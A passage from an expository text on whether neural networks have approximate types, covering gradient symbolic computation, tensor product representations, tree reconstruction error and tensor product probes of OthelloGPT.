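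More recent steering results, which seem to support the other side, don't show whether later layers respond differently in different contexts. Li and Subramani added one fixed vector to the states of many words, for example to turn past tense into the "-ing" form, and in most models a linear probe's prediction changed accordingly. But adding a fixed vector shifts a linear probe's scores by the same amount in every context, regardless of how later layers respond. A proper test would add the vector in many contexts and measure the model's own output in each.

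A representation can keep its type even when context reverses its effect. The number 5 raises the result in 10 + 5 and lowers it in 10 − 5, but it is an integer in both. In the two-neuron example, one rule covers both contexts by returning $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $-a$ if $c$ is 0. The polytope argument rules out describing an operation by one linear effect that holds everywhere. It counts against types only if the effects vary so irregularly that no short rule covers them.

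### Types for occurrences

Programmers have a similar problem with names. The variable `x` can hold a number in one function and text in another, and the program still has types. Type checkers handle this by making the judgement relative to a context:

$$\Gamma \vdash e : \tau$$

This means that in context $\Gamma$, the expression $e$ has type $\tau$. In a program, $\Gamma$ lists the types of the variables available where $e$ appears. Once $\Gamma$ is fixed, $e$ still either has type $\tau$ or does not.

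*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for language models, between the vocabulary entry "bank" and one occurrence of it in a text. The argument from context shows that many vocabulary entries have no single type, but each occurrence may still have one. An activation vector includes information from the preceding text, so later layers may be able to read the type from the vector alone. The type can also change between layers, much as a compiler turns text into a syntax tree and then into machine code, each with its own types.

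One expression can also have several types. In many programming languages, "+" adds two numbers or joins two pieces of text, depending on the types of its arguments. Homonyms such as "bat" are similar, because their meanings are unrelated and people have to learn each one.

Related meanings often follow a rule instead. Programming languages have coercion, the automatic conversion of a value from one type to another. In 3 + 0.5, many languages convert the integer 3 to the floating-point number 3.0. Linguists use the same term for what happens in sentences such as "She began the novel". "Began" needs an activity, so the listener interprets "the novel" as reading or writing the novel.

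Trott and Bergen mention a pattern of this kind, in which the name of an animal also refers to its meat, as with "chicken" and "lamb". They also found that neither of their two dictionaries gives separate senses for "novel" as a physical object ("thick novel") and as a cultural one ("best-selling novel"). A network that has a rule for extending animal names to meat should apply it to a name it has only just learned, while a network that has memorised two senses for each familiar word should fail on the new name.

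### A new type for every context

Assigning types to occurrences is uninformative if every context can have its own type. Suppose an analyst gives "bat" a different type in each of a thousand sentences. Every state then has exactly one type and no observation can count against the scheme, but the analyst can't use the first 999 types to predict the thousandth. Giving each polytope its own type has the same problem. A hundred ReLU neurons have more than $10^{30}$ possible on–off patterns, and although real networks produce far fewer, most inputs could still have a polytope to themselves. Black and colleagues avoid this by grouping nearby polytopes.

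The reply has content only if the same types recur across many words and contexts, and if the analyst fixes the rule for assigning them before looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. If the animal senses of "bat" and "crane" share a type, the same operations in later layers should work on both, and the conversions between types should come from a short list that also covers new words.

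Arora and colleagues expressed the whole vocabulary with about 2,000 shared directions, using at most five for each word. One direction connected "tie" with "trousers" and "blouse". But the directions represent topics rather than types. One groups "orchestra", "conductor", "symphony" and "Toscanini", which belong together in a text about music, although a conductor and a symphony are different kinds of thing. The verb "hire", for example, applies to a conductor but hardly to a symphony.

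A short list of senses for each token may be enough for some purposes. Wang and Kollias (2025), in *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation*, grouped the vectors that a large model produced for each token and kept only the centre of each group. They then trained a smaller model to imitate these senses and report that its performance remained competitive. This is evidence against needing a new type for every context, but it doesn't show that the large model treats the vectors in a group alike. The groups also belong to individual tokens, so the list doesn't connect the animal sense of "bat" with the animal sense of "crane".

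## How does gradient symbolic computation combine discrete structure with graded symbols?

Gradient symbolic computation (GSC) is a theory of the mind, and especially of language, that combines graded states with discrete types. A symbol can be partly present in a structure, so the last position of a word might hold half a "t". A continuous process then pushes the state towards a structure in which every symbol is either fully present or absent. Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis (2014) proposed the framework in *Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems*, partly because measurements show that speech sounds are mostly discrete but also vary by degree. Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018) worked out the mathematics of a slightly revised version in *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*.

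### Binding symbols to positions

GSC stores a structure as a tensor product representation (TPR). The modeller divides the structure into roles, which are the positions in it, and fillers, which are the symbols that occupy them. Each role and each filler has its own vector. The tensor product of a filler vector $f$ and a role vector $r$, written $f \otimes r$, is the list of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these products:

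$$y = \sum_{\text{roles}} f \otimes r$$

Suppose "cats" has the vector (1, 1) and "dogs" has (1, −1), while the role of chaser has (1, 0) and the role of chased has (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 1, −1, 1). The two sentences get different vectors because each word is bound to a role. Adding the word vectors alone would give (2, 0) for both.

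Smolensky explains in *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012) that each neuron in such a network contributes to several symbols, so a type can't attach to a single neuron. The same is true of polysemantic neurons.

The strengths in the sum don't have to be 1. Smolensky and Goldrick, in *Gradient Symbolic Representations in Grammar*, describe a small tree whose left branch holds 0.7 of symbol A and 0.2 of symbol B, and whose right branch holds 0.4 of A and −0.9 of C. We can describe the same vector as having a left branch that holds a blend of A and B, or as having a symbol A that occupies a blend of the two branches.

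### Two kinds of Harmony

Let $y_{fr}$ be the strength of filler $f$ in role $r$. A state is discrete if every role has exactly one filler at strength 1 and all others at 0. An empty role counts as holding a "null" filler. Tupper and colleagues call the set of discrete states the grid. With two fillers and two roles, the grid has four points, which form the corners of a parallelogram in activation space.

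Two scores determine where the state moves. One is Harmony, which measures how well a state satisfies the grammar or whatever other constraints apply:

$$H(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^T W y + b^T y$$

The numbers in $b$ reward or penalise particular fillers in particular roles. The numbers in $W$ do the same for pairs, so $W$ could reward a plural subject that occurs with a plural verb.

The other score is quantization Harmony, which measures how close the state is to the grid:

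$$Q(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_r \left\{ \Big[\sum_f y_{fr}^2 - 1\Big]^2 + \sum_f y_{fr}^2 (1 - y_{fr})^2 \right\}$$

The term in square brackets is zero if the squared strengths in a role add up to 1. The remaining term is zero if each strength is either 0 or 1. Both conditions are necessary because the first alone would allow two fillers at strength 0.71 in the same role, and the second alone would allow two at strength 1. $Q$ is therefore zero on the grid and negative everywhere else.

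The system tries to maximise $H + qQ$, where $q$ determines how much discreteness matters. Its state changes according to

$$dy = \nabla(H + qQ)\, dt + \sqrt{2T}\, dB$$

The first part moves the state in the direction that increases the total score fastest. The second part adds random noise, whose size depends on the temperature $T$. In the 2014 scheme, $q$ starts small and rises during the computation while $T$ falls, so the state can be a blend at the start but has to become discrete by the end.

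### From a blend to a symbol

For example, one role might have two possible fillers, A and B, with strengths $a$ and $b$. If $H = 0.3a + 0.25b$, the grammar slightly favors A.

| State $(a, b)$ | $H$ | $Q$ | Total at $q = 1$ | Total at $q = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.44 | −0.0648 | 0.375 | −0.208 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When $q$ is 1, the blend (0.8, 0.8) scores higher than both discrete states, because it gets most of the reward for A and most of the reward for B with only a small penalty. The highest-scoring state is close to the blend, at about (0.84, 0.73). Once $q$ exceeds about 2.2, a pure A scores higher than the blend, and at $q = 10$ it scores much higher.

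When $q$ is large, the landscape has a separate peak near each point of the grid. A system that starts near B and only moves uphill will stay at B, even though A is better. Noise can move the system away from B. Raising $q$ gradually also helps, because the state starts in the blend, which already contains slightly more A than B. As the blend becomes unstable, the state moves towards A.

The final state is not exactly discrete. At $q = 10$, the peak for A is at about (1.01, 0.03), and Tupper and colleagues show that the remaining distance to the grid point shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/q$. A last step rounds the state to the nearest grid point. GSC therefore approaches yes-or-no membership over time, whereas in a programming language such membership holds from the start.

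### What the theorems guarantee

Tupper and colleagues prove one result about probabilities and another about finding the best structure. If $q$ and $T$ stay fixed, the probability distribution over the system's states converges to one proportional to $e^{(H+qQ)/T}$, whatever the starting point. As $q$ grows, nearly all of this probability concentrates around the grid, and each discrete structure $x$ receives a share proportional to $e^{H(x)/T}$. In the example with A and B, the system would end up at A about 62 per cent of the time at $T = 0.1$ and more than 99 per cent of the time at $T = 0.01$.

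The other result requires $q$ to be large and fixed, one state to have the highest total score, and the temperature to fall very slowly, as $c/\log t$, where $t$ is time and $c$ is a large enough constant. The system then converges to that state with probability 1, and because $q$ is large, the state lies next to the discrete structure with the highest Harmony.

With this kind of cooling, halving the temperature means squaring the time. A system that takes 1,000 steps to reach some temperature needs a million to reach half of it. A larger $q$ makes the problem worse because it deepens the valleys between the peaks. Tupper and colleagues accept that the computation would take a long time, but they point out that proteins fold quickly even though estimates suggest that finding their best shape should also take very long. They suggest that the brain may use better cooling schedules.

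The theorems show that a continuous process can, in principle, find the discrete structure that a grammar prefers. Their proofs don't cover the schedules that GSC models normally use, in which $q$ starts small and rises. Simulations are needed to test whether a particular model finds the structure in a reasonable time.

### Types as penalties

A role resembles a field in a database record, but GSC has no rule like the one that makes a date field reject names. Tupper and colleagues assume that any filler can occupy any role, and they express restrictions as penalties in $H$. Strictly speaking, every role therefore has the same type, "any symbol", and finer types exist only as differences in score.

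*Dynamic encoding of structural uncertainty in gradient symbols* (Cho, Goldrick and colleagues, 2018) explains how the penalties can together define a grammar. Its example is a language with four sentences, "A B", "A C", "D B" and "D C". Each sentence has a small tree with a label at the top (S1 to S4) and one word on each of two branches. Every symbol incurs a penalty equal to the number of links it should have, so a label's penalty is 2 and each word's is 1. Every link that the grammar allows adds a reward of 2, so that the rewards in a correct tree cancel the penalties and the tree scores 0. If S1 requires A and B but the tree contains A and C, the tree loses one reward and scores −2.

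That tree is a simple type error, which GSC makes unlikely but does not forbid. Once $q$ is large, the tree is $e^{-2/T}$ times as likely as a correct one, or 14 per cent at $T = 1$. Among trees with a label at the top and one of the four words on each branch, 4 are correct, 24 have one wrong word and 36 have two. Together, the incorrect trees account for 49 per cent of the outcomes at $T = 1$ and about 0.03 per cent at $T = 0.2$. How reliably GSC enforces the types therefore depends on the noise, much as membership under superposition depends on interference.

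Lowering the noise doesn't remove every violation, because other rewards can outweigh a penalty. The words a listener hears also contribute to Harmony, and strong enough evidence from them can make an ill-typed structure the best one available. This flexibility may suit language, since listeners easily interpret "a good read", where a verb occupies a position meant for a noun. A type checker would need an explicit conversion rule to accept the phrase.

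A modeller who wants strict types can make the penalties larger than any possible combination of rewards. With penalties that large and no noise, an ill-typed structure could win only if no well-typed one were available. Optimality Theory, a framework for grammar that grew out of this research, similarly makes each constraint stronger than all the lower-ranked ones combined. GSC can include strict types as a limiting case, but the formalism doesn't require them.

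### A consonant that belongs to two words

French liaison is the most detailed application of graded symbols. The final "t" of *petit* ("small") is silent in *petit copain*, but speakers pronounce it in *petit ami*, where the next word begins with a vowel. In *petit héros*, it stays silent, even though *héros* also begins with a vowel sound. Speakers always pronounce the "t" in the feminine *petite*.

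Linguists disagree about which word the variable "t" is stored with. The spelling suggests that it belongs to *petit* and is somehow weak. But speakers pronounce it at the start of the next syllable, as in "pe-ti-ta-mi", so some linguists conclude that it belongs to *ami*. *Ami* would then have several stored versions, including *tami*, *zami* and *nami*.

Mistakes support the second view. Smolensky and Goldrick cite a 2011 reading study by Hornsby in which French high-school students inserted a wrong consonant 81 times: "z" 56 times, "t" 23 times and "n" twice. These are the three consonants that commonly appear in liaison, as one would expect if the students had picked the wrong version of the second word. Young children also say things like *joli nami* for *joli ami*. But this view needs an extra mechanism by which *petit* selects *tami*.

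Smolensky and Goldrick propose that the "t" belongs partly to both words. In their analysis, *petit* ends in a "t" at strength 0.5, and *ami* starts with a blend of "t", "z" and "n", each at strength 0.3. A "t" that comes from both words has a total strength of 0.8. The grammar scores each possible pronunciation as follows:

- A penalty of 10 for each unit of strength that has to be added to bring a sound up to 1.
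- A reward of 2 for each unit of stored strength that speakers pronounce.
- A reward of 1 if the start of the second word coincides with the start of a syllable.
- A penalty of 0.9 for a syllable that lacks an opening consonant.
- A penalty of 0.7 for merging two stored sounds into one.

| Pronunciation of *petit ami* | Calculation | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| No "t" | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| "t" from both words | −2 + 1.6 + 1 − 0.7 | −0.1 |
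| "t" from *petit* alone | −5 + 1 | −4 |

The merged "t" is pronounced. *Copain* and *héros* have no partial "t" to add, so the "t" of *petit* stays at 0.5, which is too weak to be worth raising to full activation.

By 0.5, Smolensky and Goldrick mean that the "t" is always there but has half the usual effect. The number is not a probability. If *petit* had a full "t" half the time and none the other half, speakers would pronounce it in half of all cases of *petit copain*. The "t" is still definitely a consonant, though its strength is graded. Its membership is graded in position rather than in kind of sound, because it belongs to the end of one word and the start of the next at the same time.

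The analysis covers 14 patterns of pronunciation and error, and Smolensky and Goldrick argue that no earlier account handles them all. But they chose the weights by hand to fit the data and acknowledge that linguists dispute some of the reported patterns. They present the analysis as an illustration of what graded symbols can do. Its outputs are fully discrete, so only the stored forms of the words are graded.

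### Parsing with several structures partly active

Graded states also appear during processing. Someone who hears "The horse raced past the barn" usually takes "raced" as the main verb and then gets stuck if the next word is "fell". Psychologists call this early commitment a garden-path error. The opposite mistake, a local-coherence error, is to ignore earlier words. In "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", readers are briefly drawn to "the player tossed a frisbee" as a sentence of its own, though the earlier words rule this out.

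Cho, Goldrick and Smolensky, in *Incremental parsing in a continuous dynamical system*, simulated both errors with the four-sentence language. After the word "A", a good parser should keep "A B" and "A C" open and exclude "D B" and "D C". Their model does this by moving into a blended state in which the trees for "A B" and "A C" are both partly active. The next word then moves the model towards one of those trees.

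The researchers compared three schedules for raising $q$, running each 400 times. With a well-chosen schedule, the model almost always reached the correct tree. If $q$ rose too quickly, the model often settled on one of the two sentences before it received the second word, as in a garden-path error. If $q$ was still too low when the second word arrived, the model hadn't separated the right blend from the others. Given "A B", it sometimes settled on "D B", which fits the second word but not the first.

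These results show how blends can be useful, since a parser that had to commit to a discrete structure after every word would have to guess. But the researchers chose the schedules and the grammar, and four sentences are much simpler than a natural language. The simulation shows that the mechanism can produce both kinds of error, but not that people make them for this reason.

The blend in the parser expresses uncertainty, whereas the half-strength "t" in *petit* does not. In *Dynamic encoding of structural uncertainty in gradient symbols*, Cho and colleagues find the probability of each tree by taking the state after some word, raising $q$ to its maximum and recording which tree the system reaches, over many repetitions. The probabilities depend on the strengths, $q$ and the noise together, so a strength of 0.5 on a tree doesn't have to mean a 50 per cent chance of ending there.

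They also link the model to reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly the less predictable it is. Psychologists measure this unpredictability with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context. In the model, an unexpected word leaves the state further below the new peak, so the state has further to climb and takes longer to settle. A simulation with a small probabilistic grammar reproduced the effect of surprisal on processing time.

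### Speech errors

When speakers mistakenly say "k" instead of "t", the sound and the mouth movements often combine properties of both consonants, as shown by measurements that Chu and Goldrick review in *Gradient co-activation of articulatory phonological representations in speech errors*. GSC's natural explanation is that both fillers were partly active in the same role when the speaker started to articulate. However, Chu and Goldrick note that researchers have proposed other causes, including a low-level feedback mechanism. A blended movement alone doesn't prove that the speaker's mental symbols were blended, since two discrete commands could also mix on the way to the muscles.

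Speech errors also follow the grammar to some extent. Goldrick and Daland's *Linking speech errors and phonological grammars* reviews evidence that slips produce well-formed sound patterns more often than ill-formed ones, though both occur. It shows that adding random noise to a network with a Harmony-based grammar accounts for this tendency. This is what we would expect if grammatical restrictions are penalties, because worse violations are rarer but still occur. A strict grammar could produce the same pattern if the errors arose at a later stage, outside the grammar.

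### Graded symbols or graded constraints

The liaison analysis explains the behaviour of *petit* by giving it a weak "t". One could instead give it an ordinary "t" and say that the rules treat this word differently. *Joint learning of constraint weights and gradient inputs in Gradient Symbolic Computation* (Nelson, 2020) proves that when the outputs are discrete, a gradient analysis can always be replaced by one of this second kind.

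Suppose a stored sound has strength $\alpha$. A graded grammar penalizes leaving it out by $\alpha M$ and pronouncing it by $(1 - \alpha)\Delta$, where $M$ and $\Delta$ are weights that apply to all words. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $M = 2$ and $\Delta = 10$, the penalties are 0.6 for leaving the sound out and 7 for pronouncing it. A discrete grammar can store the sound at full strength and set the two weights to 0.6 and 7 for this one word. Each pronunciation then gets the same score in both grammars, so pronunciation data cannot distinguish them. The gradedness could therefore lie in the constraints, with the symbols fully discrete.

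A discrete grammar with word-specific weights can reproduce a grammar with graded symbols, but the reverse isn't always true. The discrete grammar could set the two penalties to 0.6 and 4. With graded symbols, the first penalty would require a strength of 0.3 and the second a strength of 0.6, and one sound can't have both. Graded symbols therefore allow fewer grammars. This makes them the more testable hypothesis, because evidence that languages need the extra combinations would count against them.

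Nelson also warns that the proof is mathematical and doesn't show which theory describes languages better. The discrete version may need a separate constraint for every position in every word, which linguists would find unwieldy. Since the proof assumes discrete outputs, it doesn't cover the blends that the parser passes through before it settles. The objection is therefore strong against using liaison as evidence for graded symbols, but much weaker against the parsing model, where the blend keeps both options open.

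### Where the weights come from

Tupper and colleagues explicitly leave aside how a network learns the weights in $H$. GSC therefore shows that someone can design a network with approximate types, but not that training would produce one.

Nelson took a step towards such an account with a method that learns constraint weights and symbol strengths together. The data were five French forms: *petit*, *ami* and *héros* alone, and *petit* with each of the other two. Over ten runs, the average probability of the correct pronunciation was at least 98 per cent for every form. The learned strength of "t" was about 0.30 in *petit*, 0.61 in *ami* and almost zero in *héros*.

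As in Smolensky and Goldrick's analysis, both words contribute to the "t" in the learned grammar, but the larger share comes from *ami* rather than *petit*. The two results don't contradict each other, because the grammars use different constraints and the data set is tiny. But the difference suggests that the pronunciations don't determine the exact strengths, and that a claim that a symbol is "half present" needs more support than a good fit.

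The method also starts with a list of the possible sounds and positions. According to Nelson, nobody had yet tackled the full problem of discovering the discrete units as well as their strengths and the constraint weights. For types, discovering the units is the hardest part, because it means finding the list of kinds.

### Do language models work like this?

GSC describes networks designed to have fillers, roles and a grid. Trained language models also store graded values, but this doesn't mean they have the same dynamics. Smolensky and Goldrick's account of liaison relies on networks that feed their activity back into themselves and settle over time, which they distinguish from feed-forward networks, where activity passes in one direction. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and its standard design has no quantity that corresponds to $q$. It makes a discrete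 choice when it outputs a token, but that choice happens at the end of the computation and doesn't show that the internal states are close to a grid.

Superposition causes a further problem because Tupper and colleagues require the filler vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and require the same of the role vectors. The state space then needs a dimension for every combination of filler and role. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that would be a million dimensions, far more than the few thousand in a typical residual stream. GSC allows many symbols to share the same neurons, but this version doesn't allow more bindings than dimensions. If a language model uses tensor products with overlapping vectors, interference between them could shift the strengths, and the convergence theorems would not apply as they stand.

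Experiments could still test whether a trained model has something like quantization. A researcher would first have to identify the model's fillers and roles, for example by fitting tensor products to its states. If the model does have such a process, the strengths of competing fillers should move towards 0 and 1 in successive layers. The test suggested for weekdays, which checks whether later layers round an in-between state to the nearest value, would also work for fillers. A model that carried a blend of fillers through its layers unchanged might still have graded symbols, but it would lack the process that makes them discrete in GSC.

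## What is an approximately compositional representation, and how is it measured?

Researchers can fit a compositional formula to a trained network's activation vectors and measure how far the formula's vectors are from the actual ones, even though nobody chose fillers and roles for the network.

### Exact and approximate versions

A representation is exactly compositional if the vector for a whole is a fixed function of the vectors for its parts and of their arrangement. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes the condition as

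$$f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$$

Here $f$ gives the network's vector for an input, $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two parts of $x$, and $*$ is a composition function that is the same for every input. The function may treat its two arguments differently, so their order can matter. For larger structures, the rule applies again at each branch of a tree.

A representation is approximately compositional if the distance between the two sides of the equation stays below a stated limit, or is small on average. As with approximate typing, the claim is meaningful only once the researcher has specified the composition function, the distance measure and the set of inputs.

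A representation can be exactly compositional even if its parts can't be recovered from it. Andreas mentions a system that represents arithmetic expressions by their results. Each result depends only on the expression's parts, but the system represents both "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" as 5, so you can't tell from the 5 which numbers produced it.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that an expression's parts be present in the state and affect later processing. In the symbol systems they defended, the symbol "John" is literally a part of the expression "John loves Mary", and processes operating on the expression respond to that symbol. This explains why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a pattern known as systematicity.

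Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma: a network without such parts will fail to be systematic, and a network with them merely implements a symbolic system, so it gives us no rival theory of the mind. They also describe two replies. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the case for failure relies on basic features of all neural networks, so it would prove that even networks that implement symbolic systems lack systematicity, which is absurd. Robert Hadley observed in 1997 that someone could program a symbolic system to behave unsystematically, so symbols don't guarantee systematicity either.

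Saying that a network merely implements a symbolic system is a criticism only if one wants a new theory of the mind. Such an implementation would help answer the question of types, because the network would have whatever types the symbolic system has.

Paul Smolensky, who introduced tensor product representations, took a middle position. He held that only the description in terms of vectors is exact, but that a symbolic description can still be an accurate approximation, much as Newton's laws are for the motion of most planets. In a tensor product representation, the parts of a structure are terms in a sum of vectors. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, and so are the role vectors, only one combination of bindings gives the sum, so the terms can be identified from the sum, unlike in the example of the 5 above.

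Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neurocompositional computing* that human cognition depends on both continuity and compositionality. Continuity means that information is encoded in real numbers, so what a network learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten", which has a nearby vector. Compositionality means that knowledge of "lock" and "-able" carries over to "lockable". Older symbolic programs had only compositionality, and older neural networks had only continuity. They attribute part of the success of transformers to a limited combination of the two. This is hard to establish from the history of the field, because models also grew and received far more data over the same period.

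In a small controlled comparison, researchers trained networks to copy sequences of five digits, using training data that never had a 1 in position 1, a 2 in position 2, and so on. They trained 100 networks of each design and counted how many could then copy every possible sequence correctly. None of the networks with an older recurrent design could, but about a third of the transformers and over two thirds of the transformers with built-in tensor products could. Building in the structure therefore didn't guarantee that a network would learn to copy perfectly.

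Another of their examples tests whether the parts affect the network's output. A network translated commands in very simple English into sequences of actions, and a tensor product formula closely approximated its internal vectors. The researchers took the network's vector for "jump twice", subtracted the formula's vector for "twice" in its position, and added the one for "thrice". The network then produced three jumps instead of two. In a harder case, five such edits to the vector for an eight-word command changed the output from 13 actions to the 30 that the edited command required. This is the kind of effect that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, although the network was trained on extensive examples of a tiny, highly regular language.

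### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas's measure, tree reconstruction error, puts a number on the gap between a network and a compositional formula. It takes five steps:

1. Label each input with a tree that shows its parts, such as "red" and "circle".
2. Choose a composition function and a distance.
3. Give each basic part an adjustable vector, and compute a vector for every whole from them.
4. Adjust the part vectors until the computed vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.
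5. Report the average distance that remains.

Suppose a network represents a red circle as 3, a red square as 5, a blue circle as 6 and a blue square as 9, and the composition function is addition. No values for red, blue, circle and square fit exactly, because going from circle to square adds 2 for red shapes and 3 for blue ones. Setting red to 0, blue to 3.5, circle to 2.75 and square to 5.25 gives sums of 2.75, 5.25, 6.25 and 8.75. Each sum is off by 0.25, and no other values give a lower average error, so the tree reconstruction error is 0.25.

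Andreas tried the measure on vectors for two-word compounds, with addition as the composition function. Phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. Errors tended to be higher for compounds whose meaning people judged to come less from their words, but the correlation was weak (−0.34).

In another experiment, one network used short strings of characters to describe pairs of objects to a second network. Across 100 trained pairs of networks, codes with lower errors had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new objects, but they performed worse overall. Many of the low-error codes were trivial, such as one that sends the same message every time. A low error is therefore weak evidence of useful structure unless the code also distinguishes the inputs. A low error is also not necessary for generalizing,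 since two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 scored almost the same on new objects.

### Fitting fillers and roles to a trained network

Tree reconstruction error compares vectors but doesn't test whether the network can use the approximation. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) added such a test. The paper studied recurrent networks, most of which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder compressed up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder produced the output from that vector alone.

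To analyse an encoder, the researchers first guessed its roles. A digit's role could be its position (counted from the left, the right or both ends), its two neighbours, or its place in a tree. In a "bag of words", all digits have the same role, so the code records which digits occur but not their order. The researchers then trained a tensor product decomposition network to reproduce the encoder's vector. The network learned a vector for each digit and each role, summed the tensor products of the digit vectors with their role vectors, and converted the sum to 60 numbers with a learned linear map.

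The researchers then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the fitted vectors, with no further training. They called the decoder's accuracy on these vectors "substitution accuracy". In the table, a one-way network processes the digits from left to right, a two-way network processes them in both directions, and a tree network follows a tree supplied with the digits.

| Task | Encoder and decoder | Original accuracy | Best substitution accuracy | Best roles |
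|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | One-way, one-way | 99.9% | 99.2% | Both ends |
| Copy | Tree, tree | 98.9% | 95.8% | Tree |
| Copy | One-way, two-way | 94.9% | 40.0% | Both ends or neighbours |
| Copy | Two-way, two-way | 83.4% | 17.9% | Both ends |
| Reverse | One-way, one-way | 100% | 99.5% | Both ends |
| Reverse | Tree, tree | 96.2% | 61.2% | Tree |
| Interleave digits from both ends | One-way, one-way | 100% | 99.2% | Both ends |
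| Sort | One-way, one-way | 100% | 92.3% | Both ends |

The task affected the roles. For copying, positions counted from the left gave 87 per cent and positions counted from the right 11 per cent. For reversal, the figures were 6 and 99 per cent respectively. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, the bag of words reached 89 per cent, close to the best scheme. The decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did.

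Tensor product approximations fitted networks with two-way decoders badly on copying. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the fully two-way network may not have learned a robust code, since it also copied less accurately. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network with a one-way encoder and a two-way decoder copied 95 per cent of sequences correctly, but its best fit reached only 40 per cent. That network may use roles that nobody tried, or a code that isn't a tensor product.

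Four models of English sentences also had less structure than the digit networks. On three of the four tasks tested, the bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On that task, predictions from the tree-role approximation of SPINN, a tree-based model, matched the original predictions 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the bag of words. For another model, Skip-thought, no scheme matched more than 37 per cent of the predictions, little better than guessing among three answers. The result shows that a model can succeed at a language task without a clean role structure, but it doesn't show that current language models, which came later, lack one.

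### One board and 192 directions

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for the same kind of structure behind separate feature directions. It studies OthelloGPT, the board-game model whose pieces Nanda and colleagues had read with linear probes. Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent, so separate linear probes need 192 directions, and they don't show how "my piece on D3" is related to "my piece on E3".

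A tensor product probe replaces the list with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three contents. It converts the model's activation vector into a matrix $B$ and computes

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

For each square, the probe predicts the content with the highest score. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, it reached 99 per cent accuracy, as the linear probes did, but used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. One main axis of the content vectors separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the two players' pieces. This resembles a small hierarchy in which "occupied" has two subtypes.

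Lee and colleagues also used the probe to change the contents of squares inside the model. The model's predicted legal moves then matched the altered board almost without error, even after several simultaneous changes. But edits with the ordinary linear probes worked just as well. The interventions therefore show that the model uses its board representation, but they don't show that it uses squares and contents as separate parts. Lee and colleagues also searched for suitable edit strengths separately on each test case, and they explicitly don't claim that the model computes tensor products.

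### Can a flexible fit find structure anywhere?

A composition function with enough freedom can fit any set of vectors. Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree, some composition function always gives zero error, because it can be a table that lists the correct vector for each whole. Such a table is like Evans's speaker who memorises a hundred sentences. Researchers therefore have to restrict the composition function before they fit it, and test the result on held-out combinations.

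The part vectors can also have too much freedom to fit the data. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), a study of phrases in language models, removes this freedom by using the model's own vectors for the parts and fitting only the function that joins them. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) still fits the part vectors freely, but divides the tree reconstruction error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. A ratio near 1 means the real attributes explain the representations no better than random ones.

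Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the digit networks, because the linear map had about 24,000 adjustable numbers while the 40,000 training vectors contained 2.4 million, and the test sequences were new. However, if the ten digit vectors are linearly independent, and so are the six position vectors, the map can send each of the 60 digit–position pairs to any vector. A perfect fit then shows only that the code is a sum of one vector for each pair in the sequence. The vectors for "4 in first place" and "4 in second place" might have nothing in common, in which case "4" would not be a reusable part.

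An appendix to the 2018 paper contains better evidence of reuse. When the digit vectors had only three dimensions, the substitution accuracy on reversal was still 82 per cent. Every position then has to use the same three-dimensional arrangement of the ten digits, which would work poorly if each position had an unrelated code. With two dimensions, the accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

The board-game study has the most informative controls. To check whether the 192 directions were merely compressible, Lee and colleagues compressed them with a standard method that makes no use of squares or contents. With the same number of parameters, this method reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for the tensor product probe. They also made an artificial code with a random vector for each square–content pair, so that the pairs shared no structure. A tensor product probe reached 99 per cent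 on this code too, so the probe's high accuracy is no evidence that a network reuses its parts.

The arrangement of the square vectors distinguished the real model. In that model, the number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 per cent for the artificial code and 3 per cent for a probe trained on boards with randomly placed pieces. The model therefore adds some structure itself, though the method and the statistics of the game produce some of the pattern.

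These controls do not show which list of roles is correct. A version of the probe with separate vectors for rows and columns also had near-perfect accuracy, so an analyst could not use accuracy to choose between listing "square" as one type and listing "row" and "column" as two.

### Rounding to the nearest exact structure

An approximate structure is more useful if later computation can recover the exact one. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, designed an image network that recovers it. They define a soft tensor product representation as any vector within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an exact tensor product representation. The roles are properties such as wall colour and object shape, and the fillers are the values of those properties.

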